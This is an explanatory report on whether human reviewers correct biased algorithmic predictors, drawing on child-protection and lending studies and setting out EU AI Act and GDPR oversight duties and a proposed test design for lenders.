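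ESMT Berlin's *Machines can make better decisions than humans* (2023), a press release from the researchers' business school, concludes that people who keep overriding a machine do not necessarily distrust machines in general. They may never have had the chance to learn how good it is. People who keep following a machine may not have had that chance either. The researchers' model cannot show how often this happens, because it describes an idealised person who updates her beliefs by a formula over an unlimited number of cases.

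### Slow and unreliable outcomes in child protection

Child-protection staff who decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate have much less to learn from than lenders, who can at least see fairly clearly whether a borrower defaults. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, describe a Colorado agency where they ran a trial. Its teams send an investigator to about 30% of reported families. Some of the rest get a voluntary service or a visit from a family worker, but many have no contact with the agency and never find out that anyone reported them.

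The agency's predictor estimates the chance that a child will enter foster care within two years, so a worker could wait two years to learn whether a score was right. The agency also influences that outcome. Children enter foster care after an investigator has visited, so a high score that prompts a visit can help cause the placement it predicted.

New reports of abuse arrive sooner, but they depend on who does the reporting. Suppose 20% of the children in each of two groups come to harm, but teachers, doctors and police report 80% of the cases in one group and 40% in the other. The records would show harm to 16% of the first group and 8% of the second. A predictor that rated the first group as twice as risky would look accurate, and a worker who carefully checked its scores against the records would find nothing to correct. (The numbers are hypothetical.)

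Grimon and Mills found signs of this problem in their trial. Giving workers the predictor's scores reduced hospital admissions for injuries by 21% (p = 0.07). New reports to the agency fell by only 5%, which could have been chance. Reports from the police fell by 12.5% and those from people in education rose by 7.6%, but neither change was statistically significant. Grimon and Mills conclude that new reports are a noisy measure of how children are doing. Workers do not normally see hospital records, so anyone who judged the scores by later reports would have had little reason to think the scores were helping.

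### Allegheny County and the wrong scores

The best-known field evidence on people correcting a predictor comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Since August 2016, workers at its child-abuse hotline have seen a score from 1 to 20 when they decide whether to investigate a report. The score reflects the risk that the child will enter foster care or that someone will report the family again. If the foster-care score is 18 or more, the screen labels the case a mandatory investigation, and a worker needs a supervisor's approval to close it.

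Some time after the launch, the county discovered that a fault had entered zeros for some of the information about families, so workers had seen wrong scores. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) used this fault to test whether workers had noticed. They recalculated the scores and compared them with the scores workers had seen and the decisions they made. Their data cover 11,802 reports from January 2015 to December 2017 and exclude cases in which workers had no choice.

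The workers did use the scores. They investigated about 45% of reports both before and after the launch, but they chose different ones. After the launch, they investigated 71% of the reports that the correct score would have labelled mandatory, up from 58%.

The workers did not follow the scores blindly. When the screen showed a score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of the cases in which that score was too low, compared with about 30% of the others. Even when the foster-care score was more than 12 points too low, they were as likely to investigate a case that should have been labelled mandatory as one that was correctly labelled. Among families with scores of 11 to 15, investigators who visited opened a case for more than half of those whose scores were too low and 15% of the others. This suggests that the workers had spotted families who needed help.

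Workers were less good at catching scores that were too high. They corrected these mainly in the top band, where they investigated 57% of cases wrongly labelled mandatory, compared with 66% of all cases with the label. This matters for bias because a predictor that discriminates against a group of parents gives them scores that are too high. The fault had nothing to do with race, however. After the launch, the share of Black children whom workers investigated fell slightly and the share of white children rose slightly, but De-Arteaga and colleagues conclude that the tool did not appreciably change the racial disparities.

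The workers could correct the scores because they had information the predictor lacked. They had heard the call and could look up the family's history in the county's database, which still had the correct entries. They had also learned to assess families before the scores were introduced. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether staff hired after the launch would do as well, but they could not answer this with their data. The researchers did not test whether workers became better at catching wrong scores over time.

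### Allegheny County and racial disparities

Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues later reported, in 2022, that Allegheny's workers had reduced the racial disparity in the tool's advice. The county then sent them better data, and they repeated the analysis within days. The table uses figures from the repeated analysis, *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022). It shows the share of children whom the county investigated, or would have investigated, in cases where workers had a choice. The paper does not give the gaps for the period before the tool, which are calculated here by subtraction.

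| | Black children | White children | Gap, in points | Gap in the first analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 | 11.3 |
| Tool alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 | 20 |
| Workers with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 | 9 |

The workers cut the gap by more than 10 points compared with the tool alone, but hardly changed it compared with their own decisions before the tool arrived. Both comparisons are correct, but only the first suggests that the workers corrected a problem. The county never let the tool decide alone, and the 17.9-point gap is what would have resulted if the county had investigated every child with a high score.

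Dilution might explain this. But if workers had followed the tool's advice on a quarter of cases, whatever it was, and otherwise decided as before, their gap should have grown to about 10 points (calculated from the table). It did not grow, although other decisions did move towards the scores. This is some evidence that workers were selective about when to follow the tool, but it is not strong, because the families reported before and after the launch may have differed and the change of data alone moved the gaps by two or three points.

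A gap in investigation rates is also not the same as a gap in error rates. If one group of children were in more danger than the other, investigating both groups at the same rate would be unfair to the children in more danger. Stapleton and colleagues compared accuracy using what later happened to the children. The tool alone would have been 13.6 points less accurate for one racial group than for the other, while the gap for workers using the tool was 5.8 points.

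Overall accuracy was harder to determine. In the first analysis, the tool alone was right about 51.0% of children and the workers about 46.5%. With the new data, the tool was right about 48.4% and the workers about 50.4%. The researchers concluded that they could no longer say which was more accurate. They also noted that the tool's predictions affect the outcomes used to check them, and that workers were not trying to predict those outcomes. Since the researchers could not settle the question with two years of the county's records, a worker could hardly have done so from experience.

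Neither Allegheny study measured whether workers improved from month to month. The evidence is consistent with workers having better information about some cases and using it from the start.

### A randomised trial in Colorado

Comparing a county before and after a launch can mislead if the families change. Grimon and Mills avoided this by randomly choosing which families would get a score. Their trial ran from November 2020 to March 2022 and included 4,681 children. The predictor was similar to Allegheny's, but it left out race and ethnicity and could not take the new allegation into account. Teams of about five workers discussed each report and could look at the family's score if there was one. They wrote the score down in at least 73% of the cases where one was available.

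Children whose families had scores later did better on an index of hospital visits linked to abuse and neglect, by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). The workers did not investigate more families overall or focus on children with high scores. Their discussion notes suggest that with the score, they spent less effort piecing together a family's history and could pay more attention to what had changed at home and what the caller had said.

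The predictor's scores seem to have corrected a racial bias in workers' decisions. Without scores, workers were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate a Black child with a below-average predicted risk than another child at similar risk. With scores, the rates were about the same. This result rests on only 170 Black children, with as few as 23 in some groups, so the size of the effect is very uncertain.

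There are signs that the workers corrected the predictor too. Grimon and Mills estimate that using the score alone would have led to more investigations of Hispanic and low-income families, and that workers using the score did better than either the workers or the algorithm alone. If that is right, the combination achieved synergy in a real workplace. The comparison with unaided workers comes from the trial itself, but the comparison with the algorithm comes from simulations, because legal and practical obstacles ruled out a version in which nobody checked the scores.

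Grimon and Mills also tested whether workers learned from the scores. If they had, they should have made better decisions about families without scores too, and the difference between the two groups should have shrunk. The researchers divided the trial into four periods and found similar benefits in the first three. The benefit disappeared in the fourth, but children reported late in the trial had less time to show up in hospital records. The researchers call the steady benefit in the first three periods consistent with a lack of learning, but warn that their estimates for each period are imprecise. Workers said in interviews that they had not consciously changed how they handled families without scores.

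This is about whether workers learned from the predictor, which is easier to test than whether they learned about its faults. But as in Allegheny, most of what they added seems to have come from the call.

### Lenders who saw the same borrowers again

In Tian Lu's field experiment, encouraging loan officers to question an AI helped them. It is less clear whether they would learn to question it from experience alone, but a study of lenders who had no AI shows what people learn from repayments.

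Hu, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Uncovering the Source of Machine Bias*, studied 311,200 applications to an Asian company that makes small loans of about $450. Its staff decided each application by hand between January 2015 and September 2017, and approved 44%. The loans lasted one to eight months. The company recorded a default only when a payment was 90 days late, so a default on the last payment of an eight-month loan would be confirmed about eleven months after the loan was made.

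Staff approved women more often than men, and women did repay somewhat more reliably. Over the 33 months, the gap in approval rates did not shrink, and staff did not become less sceptical of men in general. The gap did shrink among people who came back for another loan, because staff could see how each person had repaid before and learned from it.

The men who most needed staff to learn this way could not benefit from it, because a good applicant whom the company rejected had no repayment record to show the next time. About 86,000 people applied only once, and the company rejected about 56,000 of them (calculated from the approval rate), so it never found out whether they would have repaid.

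Hu and colleagues use a statistical model to divide the staff's bias into a belief that men are worse credit risks, which fades as repayments come in, and a preference for women, which does not. They built this difference into the model by defining the preference as the part of the bias that repayment records cannot change, so the result does not by itself show that feedback can correct mistaken beliefs but not prejudice. The data do show a gap that persists, but it is less clear whether it persists because of prejudice or because staff learned too little.

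The staff did not learn very efficiently. They relied mostly on the latest information, so their decisions did not fit a textbook model of learning in which people gradually combine all their evidence. The signal with the most weight, 98%, was whether the borrower had shown a positive attitude to the debt when the company contacted them. The number of days a repayment was late had a weight of 1%. Attitude is a matter of opinion, so if the employees who recorded it were more inclined to see goodwill in women, the feedback would have carried the same bias it was supposed to correct.

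For one month, the company approved every applicant, which selective feedback normally prevents. This allowed Hu and colleagues to estimate how the staff would have treated applicants who turned out to be good. The staff would have approved good women at a rate 9.7 percentage points higher than good men. Removing the preference from the model reduced the gap to 6.9 points and raised the company's profit. The staff had made decisions for almost three years without discovering this, and could not have done so from their own records.

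## What this means for requiring a human in the loop

People who review a predictor's advice are in much the same position as the lending staff Hu and colleagues studied, yet European law relies on these reviewers to help prevent discrimination. The law describes in detail what they must be able to do, but not how to tell whether they do it well.

### What European law asks of the reviewer

Article 14 of the AI Act, as published by the European Commission, puts most of its duties on the provider, the company that develops a high-risk system or sells it under its own name. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, notice anomalies, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The requirement that they stay aware of automation bias is modest, since many participants in Goyal and colleagues' loan study knew that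 the model was biased and made much the same decisions as before.

The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as matching a face on camera to a name. It requires at least two competent people to separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions for policing and border control. It does not require two people to confirm lending or hiring decisions.

The deployer, meaning the bank or employer that uses the system, has its own duties under the European Commission's *Article 26*. It must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system and stop using it temporarily if it has reason to think the system puts people's rights at risk.

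Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025), in *Better together? Human oversight as means to achieve fairness in the European AI Act governance*, see a gap between the provider's duties and the deployer's. The provider chooses the oversight measures but may not know who will be subject to the system or where. The deployer knows this but mostly carries out the provider's measures, and the Act does not oblige the two to cooperate before the system goes into use. Corrêa and colleagues argue that deployers have an implied duty to define the overseers' tasks and test them.

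Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, covers decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. People subject to these decisions can ask for human intervention. A bank can stay outside the article by having a person decide, but only if that person plays a real part in the decision. EU data protection authorities wrote in 2018 that the person needs "the authority and competence to change the decision", and that a "token gesture" is not enough. A consultation document, *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), likewise treats a decision as solely automated if it involves no meaningful human intervention.

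The EU's Court of Justice went further in its 2023 judgment on Schufa, a German credit agency (case C-634/21). It held that the agency's score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it when deciding whether to grant a loan. Corrêa and colleagues take the judgment to mean that human involvement must be significant and able to influence the outcome. A bank whose officers nearly always follow the score may therefore still fall under Article 22, even if the officers are free to overrule it.

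However, a person can influence outcomes without correcting the predictor's bias. The hypothetical officer who tossed a coin to decide whether to follow the predictor's advice greatly influenced the outcomes without noticing any bias.

### When the duties start and what guidance exists

The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and to countries being slow to set up their authorities. The new dates do not depend on when the standards appear.

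A predictor already in use may stay outside the rules for much longer. Under the amended Article 111, reproduced in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, the Act covers a high-risk system that was on the market before the start date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A private bank that buys a biased loan predictor in 2027 and never changes its design might never have to meet Article 14 for it, although the GDPR and discrimination law would still apply.

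According to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026), the Commission's position is that human involvement "has no effect" on whether a system is classified as high-risk. The Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026) makes the slightly weaker claim that a hiring tool may still be high-risk even if a human formally makes the final decision.

Both rely on the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which are not binding and cover only which systems count as high-risk. The Commission plans separate guidelines on the requirements themselves. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has published its own guideline on Article 14, but *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation* (2025) describes setting clear standards for "effective" oversight as an unsolved problem. *Automation Bias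 in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) adds that the Act gives no specific guidance on how much unequal treatment by an AI is too much.

### Giving the reviewer better conditions

Luong would keep human reviewers and give them the incentives, feedback and time that Warwick Business School's article recommends. The main attraction is that banks and employers already have reviewers, and many will have to keep them.

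The case for giving people feedback is fairly good, mainly because of Jones and colleagues' chatbot experiments. The case for paying people by results is weaker, because a bonus for accuracy helps only where the predictor's bias loses money.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, covers similar ground in its self-assessment list for them, *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026). The list includes a maximum workload per shift, training on known failures, and rotation between tasks so that people do not get too used to the system. But it has no item on telling reviewers how the cases they decided turned out, which is the condition with the best experimental support.

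Luong's example also suggests withdrawing a biased tool as a different remedy. Amazon built a recruitment AI from ten years of hiring data, and it marked down CVs that contained the word "women's" and graduates of two all-women's colleges. Amazon scrapped the tool in 2018 rather than train its recruiters to correct for the bias.

### Relying on oversight only after a test

In 2023, Walter proposed that the AI Act acknowledge that human oversight sometimes fails and require a test of that oversight for every high-risk use. The test would show whether people can judge the quality of the advice and overrule it when they should, and whether feedback helps them. In an article for The Parliament Magazine, he called for randomised controlled trials as part of the assessment that a system must pass before it goes on the market. The final Article 14 contains no such requirement.

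In the policy brief, he says the Act should limit or prohibit human oversight that fails the test. In the magazine article, he says nobody should use a system in its current form if it has biases that oversight cannot prevent. A lender would often find it hard to remove the reviewer under the GDPR, because the decision would then be solely automated and Article 22 would apply. If the predictor discriminates, it is also better to stop using it in its current form, since removing the reviewer would leave its bias entirely uncorrected.

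Walter and Green would both accept a human in the loop if evidence supported it, though Walter describes Green as wanting to abandon human oversight altogether. Green's 2022 paper proposes moving the main responsibility from individual reviewers to institutions. Before going ahead, an agency would have to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that its planned form of oversight works, and get the public's approval.

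Some people defend human oversight on grounds besides error rates. Corrêa and colleagues agree that people often fail to catch an AI's mistakes, but give two further reasons to involve a person. A court can hold a person or a company liable but not an AI, and a person can consider circumstances that the system ignores. A banker interviewed for HIIG's *The Human in the Loop in automated credit lending* (2025), a German study, had assumed the bank could not offer a mortgage to parents on parental leave until a caseworker told him to process the application by hand.

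The second reason can be tested by including unusual cases and checking whether reviewers do better on them than the AI. This test does not apply to liability, since a bank might reasonably keep a named person responsible for each decision even if she does not make it more accurate. But the bank should not then count her as protection against bias.

### Correcting the model first

The EDPS warns in its checklist that oversight is not a substitute for sound design. If a system needs frequent human intervention to avoid harm, nobody should deploy it until its owner has dealt with the risk.

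The loan experiment most clearly supports correcting the predictor itself. Teams with the unbiased predictor had error-rate gaps less than half as large as teams with the biased one, and they lost less money. They benefited without training, feedback or suspicion, whereas it is uncertain whether students with the biased predictor learned to correct it at all. Luong accepts the need to correct the AI, but expects some bias to remain and sees trained staff as the remedy.

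The researchers knew how their predictor was biased because they had introduced the bias themselves. A bank has to find the bias in its model first, and may then have to choose between measures of fairness that cannot all be met when groups repay at different rates. Correcting the model also does not remove the staff's own biases. The EU Policy Lab's *Fair decision-making* (2024) reports that professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment ignored the AI's advice in line with their own preferences.

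Human review makes most sense for the faults that remain after a bank has looked for bias in its model and removed what it found. A corrected model helps every applicant from the day the bank installs it, while reviewers catch only some of the errors, and only in the files they read carefully.

### What an organisation can see that a reviewer cannot

An organisation can look for bias by pooling its cases. In the earlier calculation, detecting a ten-point gap in false positive rates took about 1,500 loans with every outcome known. A bank with 50 officers who each decide 30 applications a week handles that many in one week. It has to wait for the outcomes, but it can then count them by group without relying on anyone's memory.

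Fifty officers also make different choices. Some approve applicants whom others would reject, so the bank learns how a wider range of people repay. If the bank assigns applications to officers at random, it can compare the borrowers of strict and lenient officers and estimate how many of the applicants strict officers rejected would have repaid.

In many banks no single employee could do this even in principle. HIIG describes a traffic-light system in German lending, in which a green signal means approval and a red one rejection. Only the unclear yellow cases go to risk analysts. Front-desk staff can see the scores but cannot overrule a clear result. An analyst who works there for twenty years learns about yellow cases and almost nothing about whether the red ones deserved rejection. HIIG found that nobody had a complete overview of the process, including the institutions themselves. (Most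 of these systems follow fixed rules and do not learn from data, so the AI Act may not cover all of them.)

Pooling reduces the effect of chance but does not show whether rejected applicants would have repaid. A bank that always followed its predictor would know no more about this after 10,000 applications than after 100. To find out, it has to lend to some of the people it would otherwise reject, and it can bear the cost better than an officer whose bonus is at stake.

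For each case, the bank should also store the applicant's group, the advice, the reviewer's final decision and the outcome, and ideally what she would have decided without the advice. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, deployers must keep a system's automatic logs for at least six months, while banks follow the record-keeping rules for financial services. Six months is too short for comparing advice with outcomes, because an employer who judges new staff after a year could already have lawfully deleted the advice that led to hiring them.

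Some groups are defined by ethnicity or another characteristic that data protection law treats as especially sensitive. The Omnibus gives organisations more room to process data about these characteristics to detect and correct bias, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

The EDPS suggests that organisations track how often reviewers override the system and how many errors they detect. The override rate alone is not very informative, because it also rises when reviewers just give the advice less weight. A bank should split overrides by whether the advice was right and by the applicant's group, which it can do only once it knows the outcomes.

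### A test that a lender could run

A lender can monitor what happens to applicants under the current arrangement, but it needs an experiment to learn what would happen without the predictor or without the reviewer. The design below combines features that earlier experiments lacked, and its numbers are not taken from any source.

The lender first collects about 1,000 past applications from two groups, half good and half bad in each group, and removes names and other details that staff might recognise. The collection must include applicants the lender would normally have rejected, so for a limited period it approves a random sample of them to learn how they repay. If it samples one in twenty of these applicants, it counts each one as twenty when estimating error rates for its ordinary applicants.

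It then compares three arms:

| Arm | What it costs | What the lender would miss without it |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | Almost nothing, since the software can judge all 1,000 old cases at once | Whether reviewers improve on the advice or spoil it |
| Person alone | About 670 hours of staff time | Whether the advice makes staff more biased or less accurate than they were |
| Team | About 670 hours of staff time, plus the work of showing the advice as it would appear on the job | How people actually use the advice, which nobody can work out from the other two arms |

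The staff-time estimate assumes 40 loan officers in each arm, each judging 200 applications at five minutes apiece, or about two working days per person. The lender assigns officers to the arms at random. The same officers should not work with the AI and then without it, because they might carry its mistakes into their own decisions. For the same reason, periodically testing reviewers without the system, as the EDPS recommends, is a useful check on their skills but does not replace a comparison group that has never seen the AI's advice.

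Each officer gets 20 rounds of ten cases, randomly selected and ordered for her, which avoids the loan experiment's problem with the order of cases. The lender scores the last ten rounds and uses the first ten to see whether people improved.

Officers in the test should get only the feedback they will get at work. If the bank doesn't tell its staff how loans turn out, a test with full results after every round would measure a skill they will have no chance to acquire. A bank considering better feedback could test whether it is worth the money by adding a second team arm that receives it, which would take another 670 hours.

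The random approvals may cost more than the staff. Among applicants the biased predictor rejected, 60 in 100 turned out bad. If the same were true of 100 randomly approved applicants, and each bad one lost the bank about $12,500, the rough estimate for the loan experiment, the sample would cost about $750,000. For a company like Hu and colleagues' lender, whose loans were about $450, it would cost at most $45,000. Defaults also harm borrowers, so a lender might sample only applicants just below its cut-off, but it would then learn nothing about those further down.

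An employer could run a similar test with past job applications, for example by offering a paid work test to a random sample of the people it turned down. This costs less than hiring them but measures only part of what makes a good employee.

A test on old files leaves out anything that reviewers learn by talking to people. Allegheny's hotline workers corrected wrong scores partly because they had heard the call. Where such information matters, the organisation should randomise live cases, as Grimon and Mills did in Colorado. They simulated the AI-alone arm, as most organisations would have to.

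### What a missing arm would hide

The loan experiment shows that the answer depends on the comparison. The table's accuracy figure for a person alone is the estimate from the dilution calculation, not taken from a source.

| | Biased predictor | Unbiased predictor |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 60% | 80% |
| Person alone (estimated) | 73% | 73% |
| Team | 69.5% | 74.5% |
| Conclusion without the person-alone arm | Oversight works | Oversight does harm |
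| Conclusion without the AI-alone arm | The AI does harm | The AI helps |
| Conclusion with all three arms | People do best without this AI | The AI does best without these people |

Walter's simplest version of a test compares the results under human oversight with what would have happened without the human (the fourth row). Teams using the biased predictor would have passed easily on both accuracy and bias, although the lender would probably have made fairer and more accurate decisions by switching the predictor off.

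### Fixing the rule in advance

A test of this kind measures two error-rate gaps, accuracy, and profit in both early and late rounds, and compares each with two baselines. Some of these comparisons will look good by chance, so the lender should write down what counts as success before it sees any results. In the loan experiment, for example, profit improved only in comparison with the AI.

A reasonable rule would set three requirements for staff working with the AI. In the scored rounds, the team's accuracy must be no more than a stated margin below that of the staff or the AI alone, whichever is more accurate. The gap between groups in each kind of error must not exceed the unaided staff's gap by more than another stated margin. No group's error rates may rise by more than a set amount, because a team can also close a gap by making error rates equally high for everyone.

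A rule requiring a human in the loop should not demand that the human-AI team outperform both the person and the AI overall and also outperform the person for every group. Donahue and colleagues prove that, under their assumption, no team can meet all of these demands at once.

If the advice caused no increase in one kind of error-rate gap, a test with 40 officers in each arm would have about an 80% chance of ruling out an increase of more than seven points. The same chance of ruling out an increase of more than five points would take about 80 officers in each arm. These figures assume that staff make wrong rejections about 30% of the time and do not differ much from one another, so a real test would need more people.

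Few small lenders have enough loan officers to run this test alone. The predictor's provider could run a joint test across its customers, but it would have to check that their staff, applicants and procedures were similar enough to combine the results. The law also sets no margin for how much extra discrimination is acceptable, so each lender decides for itself until a regulator sets one.

If the team fails, the lender's next step depends on which arm did best. If people did best alone, the lender should withdraw the predictor, or correct it and test again. If the AI did best and was fair, the lender could limit overrides to the kinds of case where staff improved on the AI's advice. If the lender removed staff entirely, Article 22 would apply, and Article 14 would still require someone to oversee a high-risk system.

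A pass applies only to the version the lender tested. The EDPS recommends reassessing oversight whenever the system changes, because an update can make reviewers' knowledge of it outdated. It also suggests checking a fixed share of past decisions, for example 10%, and regularly inserting deliberate errors into reviewers' work. A lender could take these errors from the test cases, whose outcomes it already knows, and count how many wrong rejections its staff catch in each group.
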